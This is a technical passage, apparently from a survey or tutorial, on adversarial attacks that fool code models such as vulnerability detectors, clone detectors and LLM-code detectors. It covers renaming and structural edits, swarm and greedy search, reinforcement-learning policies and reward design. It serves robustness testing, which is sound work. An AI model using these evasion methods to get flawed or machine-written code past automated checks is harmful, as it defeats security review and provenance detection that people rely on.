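*HogVul* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) attacks vulnerability detectors by combining renaming with structural edits. It uses particle swarm optimisation, which moves a group of candidates, called particles, towards the best solutions found so far. Each particle is one version of the program, written as a list of names, one per variable. Some particles start with names similar to the originals and others with names drawn at random. HogVul runs 20 particles for at most 20 rounds.

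The attack records the best version each particle has reached, P, and the best that any particle has reached, G. If X is a particle's current version, each round updates its velocity V as follows:

V ← ωV + C₁(P − X) + C₂(G − X)

The first term continues the particle's previous movement, and the other two pull it towards its own best version and the swarm's. C₁ falls from 1.3 to 0.6 during the search while C₂ rises from 0.6 to 1.3, so the particles explore separately at first and converge later. The weight ω falls from 1.5 to 0.6.

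In the original method, positions are numbers and a particle moves by adding its velocity. A variable can't move part of the way from one name to another, so HogVul converts each variable's velocity V into a probability of changing its name, 1 / (1 + e^−V). A velocity of 0 gives a 50% chance and a velocity of 2 gives 88%. In one published example, a particle's version of the code renames `copied` to `read_bytes`, but the swarm's best version uses `total_read`. The update makes the particle more likely to adopt `total_read`. Occasional random changes keep the particles from becoming identical too early.

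If two rounds of renaming bring no improvement, HogVul switches to structural edits, such as turning a `while` loop into a `for` loop, starting from the best version so far. It chooses what to rewrite according to how often each structure occurs in the program, with extra weight for loops and branches. If structural edits also stop bringing improvement, it can keep the new structure and return to renaming.

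On the Devign dataset, HogVul succeeded on 89.71% of programs against CodeBERT, compared with 78.35% for ALERT, which can only rename identifiers, and 59.75% for DIP, which can only insert dead code. HogVul's lead averaged 26.05 points across three datasets and three target models, but some of that lead comes from its wider choice of edits.

HogVul has almost no advantage over stronger attacks. On Devign, it averaged 92.22% across three target models, while an attack called SLODA averaged 90.31% across only two of them, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. On those two models, HogVul averaged 89.70%, slightly less than SLODA.

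HogVul uses its queries more efficiently than ALERT. With 30,000 queries on Devign, HogVul attacked 436 programs and succeeded on 88.18% of them, while ALERT attacked 76 and succeeded on 66.05%. HogVul averaged about 69 queries per program, so its swarm of 20 must usually succeed within the first few rounds.

It is less clear how much the swarm itself contributes. Yang and colleagues compared it with MHM, greedy search and a genetic algorithm by plotting the versions each one visited, and found that the swarm's candidates ended up closest together. This shows that the swarm converged, but a search can converge on a poor solution. A better test would give all four searches the same edits and number of queries, and count successful attacks.

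### Structure first, then names: Strike

Strike, the attack by Duan and colleagues, searches for structural edits before it changes any names. It divides the program into small blocks and asks a language model for ten rewrites of each. It discards rewrites that don't parse and keeps the five most similar to the original block. Strike makes three such passes, first to insert dead code, then to rewrite loops and branches, and finally to reorder statements. Each pass starts from the best version the previous one found, and the attack stops as soon as the target model fails.

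Within a pass, Strike tests three candidates at a time. If one of them lowers A(x), the search adds further rewrites to it. If not, Strike tests another three. After two unsuccessful batches of three, it tries up to two batches of two, then up to two of one, before stopping. A pass that never finds an improvement therefore tests at most 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 12 candidates.

Renaming usually takes more queries. Strike uses the greedy search with the 180-query limit for `sum_all`, retesting every remaining variable after each change. To find replacement names, it samples 256 programs from a public collection, picks the 32 least similar to the program under attack, and gathers their identifiers. For each variable, it keeps the 30 names most similar to the current one. This is meant to introduce unfamiliar vocabulary while keeping each replacement plausible.

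Strike also continues the greedy search when no renaming lowers the score. It makes the renaming that raises the score least, and stops only after two such rounds in a row. This can get the search past a temporary setback, but it can't undo an earlier choice. In the invented example, Strike would still pick `items` and miss `queue` and `head`.

### Comparing searches with the same names

Published attacks usually differ in both their candidate names and their search, so it is hard to tell which caused an improvement. *Variable Renaming-Based Adversarial Test Generation for Code Model* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that varies them separately. It covers CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 on four tasks: authorship attribution, clone detection, vulnerability detection and classifying programs by the problem they solve.

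The benchmark takes replacement names either from random strings or from CodeBERT's suggestions, which it filters in one of two ways. "Token-based" selection keeps names similar to the original name, while "code-based" selection keeps names that leave the embedding of the whole program similar. Wen and colleagues test seven search algorithms and count six ways of ranking the variables, although their results list five. The table gives average success rates over all tasks and models. The last column compares the number of queries with that of greedy search, using token-based names.

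| Search | Token-based names | Code-based names | Queries relative to greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.14% | 50.98% | 1.0 |
| RNNS | 45.76% | 51.70% | 1.1 |
| PWVS | 46.13% | 51.81% | 1.3 |
| Beam (two versions) | 46.10% | 52.32% | 1.8 |
| CodeAttack | 46.03% | 50.37% | 5.4 |
| Genetic algorithm | 49.28% | 53.52% | 6.2 |
| MHM | 38.00% | 37.16% | 7.1 |

RNNS and PWVS are variants of greedy search. RNNS ranks variables by trying real replacement names on them, and PWVS recalculates each variable's effect after every change. The version of CodeAttack here only renames variables. The published query counts are in the tens of thousands, far more than a greedy pass over an ordinary function should need, so the ratios are more reliable than the totals.

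Better names helped at least as much as a better search. With token-based names, moving from greedy search to the genetic algorithm added 4.14 points and took about six times as many queries. Keeping greedy search but switching to code-based names added 5.84 points and took 1.4 times as many queries. Some of the second gain may come from having more names to try, since the code-based lists held up to 90 names per variable and the token-based lists only 30.

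Code-based names were also easier to spot. In a small study, three developers judged 21 to 35% of them abnormal, compared with 6 to 10% of token-based names and at least 97% of random strings.

The ranking of variables mattered much less. With beam search and code-based names, a random order gave an average success rate of 51.40%. The best ranking method, which tried replacement names and updated the order after every change, gave 53.44% but used more than twice as many queries.

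The genetic algorithm did best on average, but not in every setting. Against CodeBERT on vulnerability detection, it succeeded on 41.08% of programs, compared with 54.92% for beam search. Since different searches succeed on different programs, Wen and colleagues also ran them in pairs. The second search in each pair starts over from the original program, whereas ALERT's genetic stage builds on what its greedy pass found.

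The best pair overall was RNNS with the genetic algorithm, using code-based names, which averaged 61.41%, compared with 47.78% for standard ALERT. The largest gain was in authorship attribution, where the new combination reached 74.64% and ALERT 52.07%. The headline claim that it beats ALERT by up to 22.57% refers to this difference, which is in percentage points.

About half of that gain comes from the names. ALERT's own search reached 63.44% on authorship attribution when it used code-based names, so the names account for 11.37 points and the different pair of searches accounts for the other 11.20. The test set for this task had only 132 programs, and each model classified about 100 of them correctly, so the whole gain is roughly 23 programs per model.

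ALERT also did slightly worse on average than the genetic algorithm alone, which reached 49.28% with the same token-based names. This fits the `sum_all` example, in which the greedy pass gives the genetic algorithm a starting population without `queue` or `head`. If a greedy attack fails with queries left, a tester may do better to return to the original program and try a different kind of search.

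### Strike against four earlier attacks

Duan and colleagues compared Strike with ALERT, BeamAttack, ITGen and CODA. ITGen uses a statistical model of earlier results to choose which renamings to test. CODA combines renaming with code structures from programs with the opposite label. The table shows success rates averaged over CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5.

| Attack | Clone detection | Vulnerability detection | Summarisation |
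|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | 35.50% | 98.54% | 73.51% |
| CODA | 24.55% | 93.32% | not applicable |
| ITGen | 20.65% | not run | not run |
| ALERT | 17.85% | 61.10% | 48.44% |
| BeamAttack | 14.16% | not run | 37.26% |

ALERT was the only rival that could run on all three tasks. ITGen's released code supports only clone detection. CODA needs programs with opposite labels, so it cannot run on summarization, which has no labels. BeamAttack's release needs variable names sorted by statement type but omits the code that sorts them, so Duan and colleagues could not apply it to their vulnerability dataset. They left each attack on its recommended settings, so the attacks did not have equal query budgets. ALERT's three individual results for vulnerability detection average 63.10%, two points above the published figure, but this does not affect the order.

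Strike had the highest success rate against every model on every task. Averaged over all tasks and models, it succeeded on 69% of programs, compared with 55% for a version of Strike that only renames and 42% for ALERT. Roughly half of Strike's lead over ALERT therefore comes from structural edits. The rest comes from its names and its greedy search, but this experiment can't separate their effects.

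Strike's lead over CODA is more informative because both attacks can change structure and names. The lead was 11 points on clone detection but only 5 on vulnerability detection, where almost any attack with structural edits seems to succeed. Two newer models were no harder to attack. Against Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, Strike succeeded on 99.96% of the vulnerability-detection programs and CODA on 96.18%, and Strike used about half as many queries.

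Strike's query count varied widely between tasks. Against CodeBERT, it averaged 155 queries per program on summarisation, 906 on clone detection and 1,505 on vulnerability detection. The count can also depend heavily on which language model writes the structural edits. When Duan and colleagues replaced OpenChat-3.5 with GPT-5-nano, the average for vulnerability detection against CodeGPT fell from 1,409 queries to 332, and the success rate fell from 98.82% to 91.54%. ALERT used the fewest queries on vulnerability detection, so a tester who can make only a limited number of queries could run it first and use Strike only on the functions where ALERT fails.

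## Training a policy to make the edits

Instead of repeating a search like Strike's for every function, a learned attack trains a policy beforehand to propose the edits.

### Editing as a sequence of decisions

The state is the current program, and each action is an edit. Suppose an episode starts with the `sum_all` function. The policy gives a probability to every allowed edit, and the attack samples one, such as renaming `values` to `queue`. A rewriting tool makes the change. The policy then takes the renamed function as input, and the attack samples another edit, renaming `count` to `head`. The target model now gives a wrong label, so the episode ends with a reward of 1. If the attack had reached its edit limit first, the reward would have been 0.

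Call this episode τ = (s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, s_T, a_T), where s_t is the program before edit number t, a_t is the edit, and T is the number of edits. Zhang and colleagues, who built CloneGen, write its probability as

p_θ(τ) = p(s₁) · ∏ π_θ(a_t | s_t) · p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t), multiplied over t = 1 to T

Here p(s₁) is the probability of drawing this program from the training set, and π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the policy with weights θ chooses edit a_t given s_t. The last factor is the probability that the edit turns s_t into s_{t+1}. It equals 1 if the rewriting tool always makes a given edit the same way.

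Training tries to raise J(θ), the average of the total reward R(τ) over all possible episodes. The standard result for its gradient, E[ R(τ) · ∇ log p_θ(τ) ], follows because the gradient of a probability p equals p times the gradient of log p. Taking the logarithm also turns the product above into a sum, in which only the policy's own probabilities depend on θ. Subtracting a number b from the reward then gives

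∇J(θ) = E[ (R(τ) − b) · Σ ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) ], summed over t = 1 to T

E is the average over episodes sampled from the current policy. Each term ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the direction in which to move the weights to make edit a_t more likely in state s_t. The number b is a baseline, such as the average reward in recent episodes. The update makes an episode's edits more likely if its reward is above b and less likely if it is below. Training then changes the weights by θ ← θ + η∇J(θ), where η is the learning rate, and samples new episodes.

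This formula gives every edit in an episode the same credit. That helps with pairs such as `queue` and `head`, where each renaming does little damage alone, because the first renaming shares in the reward for the second. But a useless edit also gets credit whenever it appears in a successful episode. Averaging over many episodes is the only way to distinguish useful edits from useless ones, and each episode uses queries.

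### One update, worked through

Suppose the policy is choosing between two new names for `buffer`, and that `queue` changes the target model's prediction while `data` does not. The policy gives each name a logit, a raw score that can be any number, and converts the logits z into probabilities:

π(queue) = e^z_queue / (e^z_queue + e^z_data)

Both logits start at 0, so each name has a probability of 0.5. The attack samples `queue` and earns a reward of 1. With a baseline of 0.5, R − b is 0.5. The derivative of log π(queue) is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 with respect to the logit for `queue` and −0.5 with respect to the logit for `data`. With a learning rate of 0.1, the changes are

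`queue`: 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = +0.025

`data`: 0.1 × 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.025

The probability of `queue` rises from 0.5 to about 0.5125.

If the attack had sampled `data` instead, the reward would have been 0 and R − b would have been −0.5, so the two logits would have moved by the same amounts in the same directions. Without a baseline, sampling `queue` would move each logit by 0.05, and sampling `data` would change nothing. The average movement is 0.025 either way, but without the baseline the size of each update depends on which name the attack samples.

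RL-ATTACK, the trained attack on text models by Chen and colleagues, does not subtract a baseline from the reward in its published update. Part of the reward is a similarity score that is usually positive, so the update can make a failed edit more likely just because the policy sampled it. Successful edits become more likely by a larger amount, so the policy should still improve, but it probably needs more samples than it would with a baseline.

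At this learning rate, it would take about 66 updates like this one to raise the probability of `queue` to 0.9, each requiring at least one query. A search could have tried both names with two queries, so training would be inefficient if the policy learned only about this function. In practice, each update also affects the policy's choices on other programs.

### Reusing episodes with PPO

After each policy update, the episodes already collected come from an old version of the policy. The basic method discards them and samples new ones, which requires more queries. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which CloneGen uses, makes several updates from each batch of episodes.

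To do this, PPO weights each old action by the ratio ρ = π_θ(a | s) / π_old(a | s), where π_old is the policy that collected the episodes. After the update above, ρ for `queue` is 0.5125 / 0.5 = 1.025. If the current policy drifts far from the old one, the ratios can become extreme and a few episodes can dominate the update. The standard version of PPO therefore maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

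A is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than expected. The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is usually 0.2. If `queue` has a positive advantage, raising its probability above 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 brings no further gain from this batch. To raise it further, the tester has to collect new episodes and confirm that the renaming still works.

### QMDP: estimating what an edit is worth

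Q-learning estimates the long-run value of each edit instead of adjusting its probability directly. Q(s, a) is the predicted total reward for making edit a to program s and then continuing with the best edits available. After each edit, the method corrects its estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the edited program, and the maximum is over the edits a′ available next. The learning rate α controls the size of the correction, and the discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

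In the `queue` and `head` example, suppose α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and every estimate starts at 0. The first time the attack makes both changes, the second one succeeds and earns a reward of 1, which raises the estimate for choosing `head` after `queue` to 0.5. The next time the attack chooses `queue` first, that edit earns no immediate reward, but it leads to a program whose best next edit has an estimate of 0.5, so the estimate for `queue` rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. Greedy search rejects `queue` because another name does more damage immediately, but Q-learning can learn to prefer `queue` because choosing `head` next makes the attack succeed.

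QMDP, by Tian and colleagues, applies Q-learning to structural edits. It attacks models that classify programs by what they do, including an LSTM, which reads code as a sequence of tokens, and ASTNN, which uses the syntax tree. According to the review by Chen and colleagues, QMDP uses Q-learning to handle the enormous number of program versions possible when several kinds of edit can apply in several places.

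*Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense Methods for Deep Learning Models* (Pan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lists what appears to be the same attack, with five kinds of edit. The attack can swap the branches of an `if` statement, convert loops, split or merge declarations, separate a variable's declaration from its initialization, and replace C's `scanf` with C++'s `cin`. Swapping the branches preserves behaviour only if the tool also negates the condition. After the last edit, the code is no longer valid C.

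Neither survey specifies QMDP's reward or whether it keeps its estimates from one program to the next. If QMDP starts from zero on every program, it is a search-based attack that uses reinforcement learning, and all its queries belong in its attack-time query count.

### CloneGen: one transformation per step

CloneGen uses reinforcement learning to train an agent to fool clone detectors. The agent edits a program until a detector no longer classifies the result as a clone of the original. It trains against TextLSTM, a detector that reads each program as a plain sequence of tokens, encodes both, and predicts whether they do the same job.

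Each step has four parts:

1. A bidirectional LSTM, a network that reads the tokens in both directions, turns the current program into a vector. This vector is the state.
2. The agent's network takes the vector and gives a probability to each of 15 transformations.
3. CloneGen applies the chosen transformation and encodes the new program.
4. TextLSTM compares the new program with the original. If it no longer classifies them as clones, the episode ends with a large reward. Otherwise the agent receives a smaller reward signal and chooses again.

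The transformations include renaming, converting loops, splitting `int b=0;` into a declaration and an assignment, replacing a constant with a calculation, and inserting code that never runs.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the size of the problem with a short C program that works out which banknotes make up a given sum. It has 45 places that allow at least one transformation, including 18 constants, five variable names and four `for` loops. Choosing whether to change each place gives 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, combinations. The researchers edited the program by hand, combining renaming with changes to loops, constants and statement order, and none of the three detectors they tried matched the edited version with the original.

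With only 15 possible actions, the agent has far fewer options at each step but also less control. It can choose to convert a `for` loop, but not which of the program's four `for` loops to convert. Zhang and colleagues do not explain how CloneGen picks one, or whether it converts them all. Six of the 15 transformations don't apply to this program because, for example, it has no `while` loop or `switch` statement. An untrained agent that chose evenly would therefore waste 40% of its first steps. A common remedy is to set the probability of inapplicable actions to zero, which a tester can do without any queries. CloneGen instead uses its reward to discourage edits that leave the text nearly unchanged.

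Some of CloneGen's rules are described as semantics-preserving but can change what a program does. The published rule for `for` loops moves the update step to the end of the loop body, which makes a program hang when the body contains `continue`. Another rule deletes statements that print debugging messages, which changes the program's output. A bad rule does more damage in training than in a search, where it spoils only the programs it changes. If a broken edit fools the detector during training, the agent earns a reward and learns to use that edit more often. The tester therefore needs to reject invalid programs before they earn a reward, as well as when counting successes at the end.

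Zhang and colleagues describe the encoder that supplies the agent's state as the same model as the clone detector, TextLSTM. If the encoder also has the detector's trained weights, the agent receives some of TextLSTM's internal information, so the attack on it isn't strictly black-box. This would not affect the results for the other two neural detectors in the study, because the agent did not train against them. Zhang and colleagues also applied the agent to all 52,000 programs in their dataset and describe no held-out set. Their results therefore can't show how well the agent handles unseen programs, and handling those is the main reason to train a policy.

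### CARL: all the changes in one step

CARL consists of a code encoder followed by a perturbation prediction layer, which proposes replacement tokens. Both parts start from the version of CodeBERT trained to fill in masked tokens. This is a better starting point than an untrained network because CodeBERT already suggests tokens that suit the surrounding code. Policy gradient training then shifts CARL's suggestions towards tokens that lower the target model's performance.

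CARL proposes its changes from the original program alone, which Chen and colleagues describe as a single prediction step. CloneGen's agent makes one edit, takes the new program as its input, and chooses again. To make ten edits, an agent like CloneGen's runs its network ten times, while a one-step policy runs its network once.

The two also differ in what they can learn. RL-ATTACK has a similar design and a fully published formula, which shows how a one-step policy can work. Its encoder, BERT, turns each token t of a text x into a vector h_t. An output layer with weights W and biases b then gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of replacing it:

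softmax(W·h_t + b)

The softmax function converts logits into probabilities, as in the two-name example. The probability of a complete edited text x′ is the product of the probabilities of its replacements:

A_θ(x′ | x) = ∏ A_θ(t′_j | x), multiplied over the changed positions j

Each factor depends on the original text x and not on the other replacements. Suppose such a policy renames `values` to `queue` or `items` with a 50% chance each, and `count` to `head` or `size` with a 50% chance each. It will produce `queue` with `head` only a quarter of the time. An agent that edits repeatedly could learn to choose `head` whenever `queue` is already in the program, and would then produce the pair half the time. Training can partly make up for this by pushing the one-step policy towards a single good pair, but the policy still can't react to an edit it has just made.

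Consistent renaming is a more basic problem. In `sum_all`, the name `values` occurs twice. A policy that treats each token separately could change only one occurrence, and the function would no longer compile. The attack therefore has to choose one name per variable and copy it to every occurrence. Models such as CodeBERT also split long names into fragments, so one renaming may require several tokens.

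Text attacks can ignore these constraints. In one of RL-ATTACK's examples, replacing the full stop at the end of a sentence with the letter "g" changed BERT's answer from "entailment", at 92% confidence, to "neutral", at 58%. A reader would take the stray letter for a typo. Replacing a semicolon with a letter in the same way would stop a C program from compiling.

Chen and colleagues report that CARL maintains code quality, but they do not specify which tokens it may change, how many, or whether it renames variables consistently. These details greatly affect what its success rate means. If CARL may replace any token, its rules are closer to those of *CodeAttack* than to those of ALERT, and many of *CodeAttack*'s outputs were not valid code.

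Chen and colleagues also don't specify what CARL queries during training. Its reward depends on how well the attack works, which it may measure on the target model or on a surrogate model. That measurement may require class scores, token logits or only the generated text. A tester needs to know this before training a similar policy, because a service that returns only text may not provide enough feedback.

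CARL's tests covered five target models: CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, CodeT5, UniXcoder and CodeGeeX2. CodeBERT shares its starting weights with CARL, which may have given the policy an advantage against that model.

### Using a trained policy inside a search

A tester can also train a policy to supply candidates and leave the final choice to a search. RL-ATTACK does this against text classifiers. During training, it picks random positions in a text, samples a replacement for each from the policy, and uses the target model's response to update the policy. Because the positions are random, the policy should learn to find an effective replacement wherever the attack needs one.

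At attack time, RL-ATTACK works much like ALERT's greedy pass. It ranks the tokens by masking them, then tries replacements for the most influential ones. Unlike ALERT, it gets these replacements from a policy trained against the target model rather than from a general-purpose language model.

This combination limits the harm from an imperfect policy, because the search can try the policy's second suggestion if the first fails. But the attack still needs queries for every new input, to rank the tokens and to test the candidates.

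The policy can have few weights to train. Chen and colleagues kept BERT's encoder fixed and trained only about 0.6 million of the model's 109.5 million weights, mostly in a single layer before the output. They trained on one set of examples, used a second to choose the best saved version of the policy, and reported results on a third. The same split would work for code, as long as near-identical functions stay in the same set.

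Training a policy to make the edits seems to be uncommon in attacks on code models. Of the 17 evasion attacks in Pan and colleagues' 2026 table, only one, apparently QMDP, uses reinforcement learning. Strike uses a ready-made language model to write its structural edits, and Zhu and colleagues use AI agents, but neither trains a policy on the target model's mistakes.

Experiments by Zhu and colleagues suggest where a trained policy might be useful. They compared edits written by AI agents with edits made by fixed rules and found similar effects for four of five kinds. The exception was renaming, where the agents invented misleading names to suit the context. This makes sense if the choice of edit matters most when there are many options. A fixed rule can convert a loop about as well as a language model can, but it can't identify which of thousands of names will mislead.

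Zhu and colleagues also found that most kinds of edit became less effective when they were limited to functions involved in the crash the target had to trigger. By default, edits could appear anywhere in the repository. A policy that takes one function as input could not find useful places to edit elsewhere in the repository.

### When training fails

An untrained policy may almost never succeed. If one episode in a thousand changes the target model's answer, a batch of 100 episodes has about a 90% chance of containing no successes. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, every episode in such a batch gets the same score, so the policy has nothing to learn from.

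Training usually rewards partial progress. RL-ATTACK rewards the agent for lowering the target model's confidence, which requires access to class scores. CloneGen combines the detector's yes-or-no decision with feedback based on how much each edit changes the program's text. This feedback gives the agent a signal at every step, but a large change to the text doesn't necessarily bring the agent closer to fooling the detector.

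A large number of possible actions makes success rarer still. *URET* (2023), a toolkit for testing the robustness of many kinds of model, uses deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the Q values. This method normally works with 2 to 16 actions, and *URET* found that a randomly initialised network had little chance of success with the toolkit's much larger set. CloneGen's 15 transformations fall within the normal range, but a policy that can replace any token has far more actions to choose from. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 entries, so three replacements at fixed positions give about 28 trillion combinations.

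URET addresses this by preparing a successful sequence of edits for each training input. At each training step, the method draws its next edit from one of three sources, one of which is this prepared sequence. The network therefore trains on successful sequences from the start instead of having to find them all by chance. For code, a tester could prepare the sequences with a search-based attack such as ALERT. The queries used by that search would then count toward the total used for training.

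Splitting a decision into parts also helps. With three variables and 30 candidate names for each, a policy that picks a variable and a name together has 90 options. If it picks the variable first, it chooses from 3 options, then from 30. Filtering the candidate names can also reduce the options, but the policy will then miss any useful name that the filter removed.

The opposite problem is a policy that settles on one edit too soon. Suppose that `queue` works on many of the early training programs, and its probability rises to 0.99. The attack now tries `data` in only about one sample in a hundred, so it rarely finds the programs on which `data` would have worked better. The updates also shrink. In the two-name example, the average movement of each logit is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of `queue`. This falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to 0.0099 at p = 0.99, so the logits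 move about 25 times more slowly.

In CloneGen, the agent could collapse onto inserting dead code, because a program can hold any amount of it and the action is always available. Zhang and colleagues add a penalty that grows with each insertion. The penalty is a precaution, since they do not report that the agent collapsed onto this edit without it.

A more general safeguard is to reward variety with an entropy bonus. The tester adds βH to the training objective, where β sets the strength of the bonus and

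H = −Σ π(a | s) · log π(a | s), summed over the possible edits a

With two edits to choose from, H is 0.69 when they are equally likely and 0.06 when one has a probability of 0.99. The bonus therefore discourages the policy from becoming certain unless the extra reward exceeds the lost bonus. If β is too large, the policy stays close to random.

Settling on one edit can be a reasonable result if the target model has a weakness that the same renaming exposes in most programs. To check this, the tester can apply the policy's most frequent edit to every program in a held-out set. If that edit alone succeeds nearly as often as the policy, the tester has found a simple weakness and can test for it in future without a trained policy.

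## Designing the reward

A policy that earns 1 for success and 0 for failure has little to learn from early in training. Once it starts to succeed, it earns the same reward however badly the edit damages the code.

A policy allowed to change operators could turn the loop condition `i < n` into `i <= n`, so that the loop reads one element past the end of an array. A vulnerability detector that then changes its answer from "safe" to "vulnerable" is correct, but a reward based on the original label counts this as a successful attack. Training would strongly reinforce the edit, because it applies to many loops and would be rewarded even against a perfect detector.

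Limiting the policy to semantics-preserving edits stops it from changing what the program does, but the code may still look odd. If renaming `buffer` to either `xq7` or `queue` would fool the target model, both edits get the same reward. A tester who prefers `queue` has to build that preference into the reward or the rules for allowed edits.

### Weighing damage against quality

A common solution is to add two scores. Let E(x, x′) be the amount by which the edit lowers the target model's confidence in the correct answer, and let Q(x, x′) be the quality of the edited code, for example its similarity to the original. The reward is

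R(x, x′) = α · E(x, x′) + (1 − α) · Q(x, x′)

where the tester chooses a weight α between 0 and 1. The table shows how this choice affects three options for `buffer`, using invented scores.

| New name | E | Q | Reward at α = 0.3 | Reward at α = 0.5 | Reward at α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `buffer` (no edit) | 0.00 | 1.00 | **0.70** | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| `queue` | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.68 | **0.60** | 0.44 |
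| `xq7` | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.45 | **0.57** |

The highest-scoring choice depends on α. `xq7` scores higher than `queue` when α is above about 0.71. When α is below one third, the policy gets the most reward by leaving the program unchanged, because an unedited program has the maximum similarity score. One remedy is to count quality only when the attack succeeds, but then the policy again receives almost no reward early in training.

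The weight can also be misleading if one score varies much more than the other. In the Strike experiments, the average embedding similarity of every attack fell between 93 and 99%. At α = 0.5, moving from the bottom of that range to the top adds only 0.03 to the reward, while lowering the target model's confidence by 0.4 adds 0.2. Differences in reward therefore come almost entirely from damage, even though the two scores have equal weights. To correct this, the tester can score a sample of edits before training and divide each score by its standard deviation.

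CARL's reward also has an effectiveness part and a quality part, according to the review by Chen and colleagues. The review gives no formula or weight for either part, and no results for a version trained with only one of them, so it is unclear how much of CARL's code quality comes from the reward and how much from its CodeBERT starting weights. A tester could train the same policy with and without the quality part and compare the results.

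### CloneGen's reward, step by step

Zhang and colleagues give CloneGen's reward in full. After each edit, the agent receives one of two amounts:

- If the clone detector no longer matches the new program with the original, the agent receives +10 and the episode ends.
- If the detector still matches them, the agent receives −0.5 × s, where s is the similarity between the new program's text and its text one step earlier.

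If the edit inserted junk code, CloneGen also subtracts 0.5 × c, where c is the number of junk insertions so far in the episode. Zhang and colleagues chose the three constants empirically.

The similarity is s = 1 − d/L, where d is the edit distance between the two versions and L is the length of the longer one. In a 200-character program, changing 10 characters gives s = 0.95 and a penalty of 0.475, while changing 60 gives s = 0.70 and a penalty of 0.35.

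The published description of CloneGen's reward contradicts itself about edits that change nothing, such as converting a `while` loop in a program that has none. By the formula, d is 0, so s is 1 and the agent receives the full penalty of 0.5. But the text says that s is 0 for unchanged code, which would make the penalty zero. Changing nothing would then be the best outcome short of success, so the agent could learn to pick transformations that don't apply. Only the formula fits the stated aim of helping the agent learn faster. Anyone reimplementing CloneGen should check that an edit with no effect receives a reward of −0.5.

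Even with the correct formula, the penalty doesn't encourage good code. It is smallest for edits that change the most text, whereas a quality score would usually favour small changes. It also compares each version with the previous one instead of the original. If the agent converts a `for` loop to a `while` loop and then back, both steps count as changes even though the final program is nearly the same as the original. Comparing each version with the original would fix this.

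The charge for junk code grows with each insertion. If the count starts at zero, the first insertion is free, the second costs 0.5 and the third costs 1. The total for n insertions is

0.5 × (0 + 1 + … + (n − 1)) = 0.25n(n − 1)

The total penalty is therefore 7.5 for six insertions. For seven it is 10.5, which is more than the reward for success. If the count starts at one, the total reaches 10.5 at six insertions.

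The agent may still make a seventh insertion, because it has already incurred the penalties for the first six. If the seventh fools the detector, that step alone earns 10 − 3 = 7. The whole episode then scores about −3.5 if the text penalties for the six failed steps are close to their maximum, but an episode of small edits that fails for more than seven steps scores even lower. The insertion penalty therefore discourages heavy use of junk code mainly when the agent has a better way to succeed. It also ignores program length, although seven extra lines matter much more in a ten-line function than in a 500-line file.

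### Using rules instead of weights

A weighted-sum reward lets the policy trade one goal for another, so it is a poor way to enforce a requirement that must always hold. If "the program still works" is one term in the sum, an edit that breaks the program can still get a high reward by doing enough damage to the target model's answer. The tester should instead forbid edits that break the program or give them no reward.

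Yin, Li and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training*. Their search, MIST, attacks models that judge whether a person or a language model wrote a piece of code. MIST changes code only by renaming identifiers and applying rewriting rules meant to preserve behaviour. Its objectives therefore include no term for correctness, which works only if the rules do preserve behaviour.

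Rules can also enforce quality. ALERT, by Yang and colleagues, limits each variable to a list of plausible names. RNNS limits the length of a new name and its similarity to the old one. *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search* (2023) reports that RNNS still had a higher success rate than ALERT and MHM on all 18 target models tested. A trained policy can follow such rules if the tester sets the probability of every forbidden edit to zero.

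A rule still requires choosing a limit. With the invented scores for `buffer`, a minimum quality of 0.7 rules out `xq7`, but with a minimum of 0.25 it is chosen. Still, a limit is often easier to justify than a weight. A team can discuss whether an attack should rename at most two variables, while few people would have a view on whether α should be 0.6 or 0.7. However, the policy gets no extra reward for doing better than the limit requires, so many of its edits may only just meet the limit.

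### Keeping several trade-offs

A third approach is to postpone the choice. Multi-objective search looks for a set of solutions with different trade-offs, and the tester picks from them afterwards. *Effective Universal Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks using a MOE Approach* (2021) gives the general form:

minimise f₁(x), f₂(x), …, f_k(x), subject to gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every constraint i

One solution dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A solution is Pareto-optimal if no permitted solution dominates it. In the `buffer` example, all three options are Pareto-optimal, because any option that does more damage than another also has lower quality.

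A fourth name, `data`, might have an effect of 0.45 and a quality of 0.45. It is also Pareto-optimal, because it has a larger effect than `queue` and higher quality than `xq7`. But no value of α ranks it first. Its reward is always 0.45, while `queue` scores higher whenever α is below 0.875 and `xq7` scores higher whenever α is above 0.5. A weighted sum can therefore miss some reasonable compromises altogether.

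*Adversarial Example Generation using Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization* (2020) describes a method called MOEA/D that can find them. It solves many single-score problems at once, each with different weights. One version of the score is

g(x) = maxᵢ λᵢ · |fᵢ(x) − zᵢ*|

where zᵢ* is the best value found for objective i, λᵢ is its weight, and a lower g is better. Among the four names, the best effect is 0.60 and the best quality is 1. With weights of 0.8 on effect and 0.2 on quality, `data` scores 0.12, `xq7` scores 0.14 and `queue` scores 0.16, so `data` comes first.

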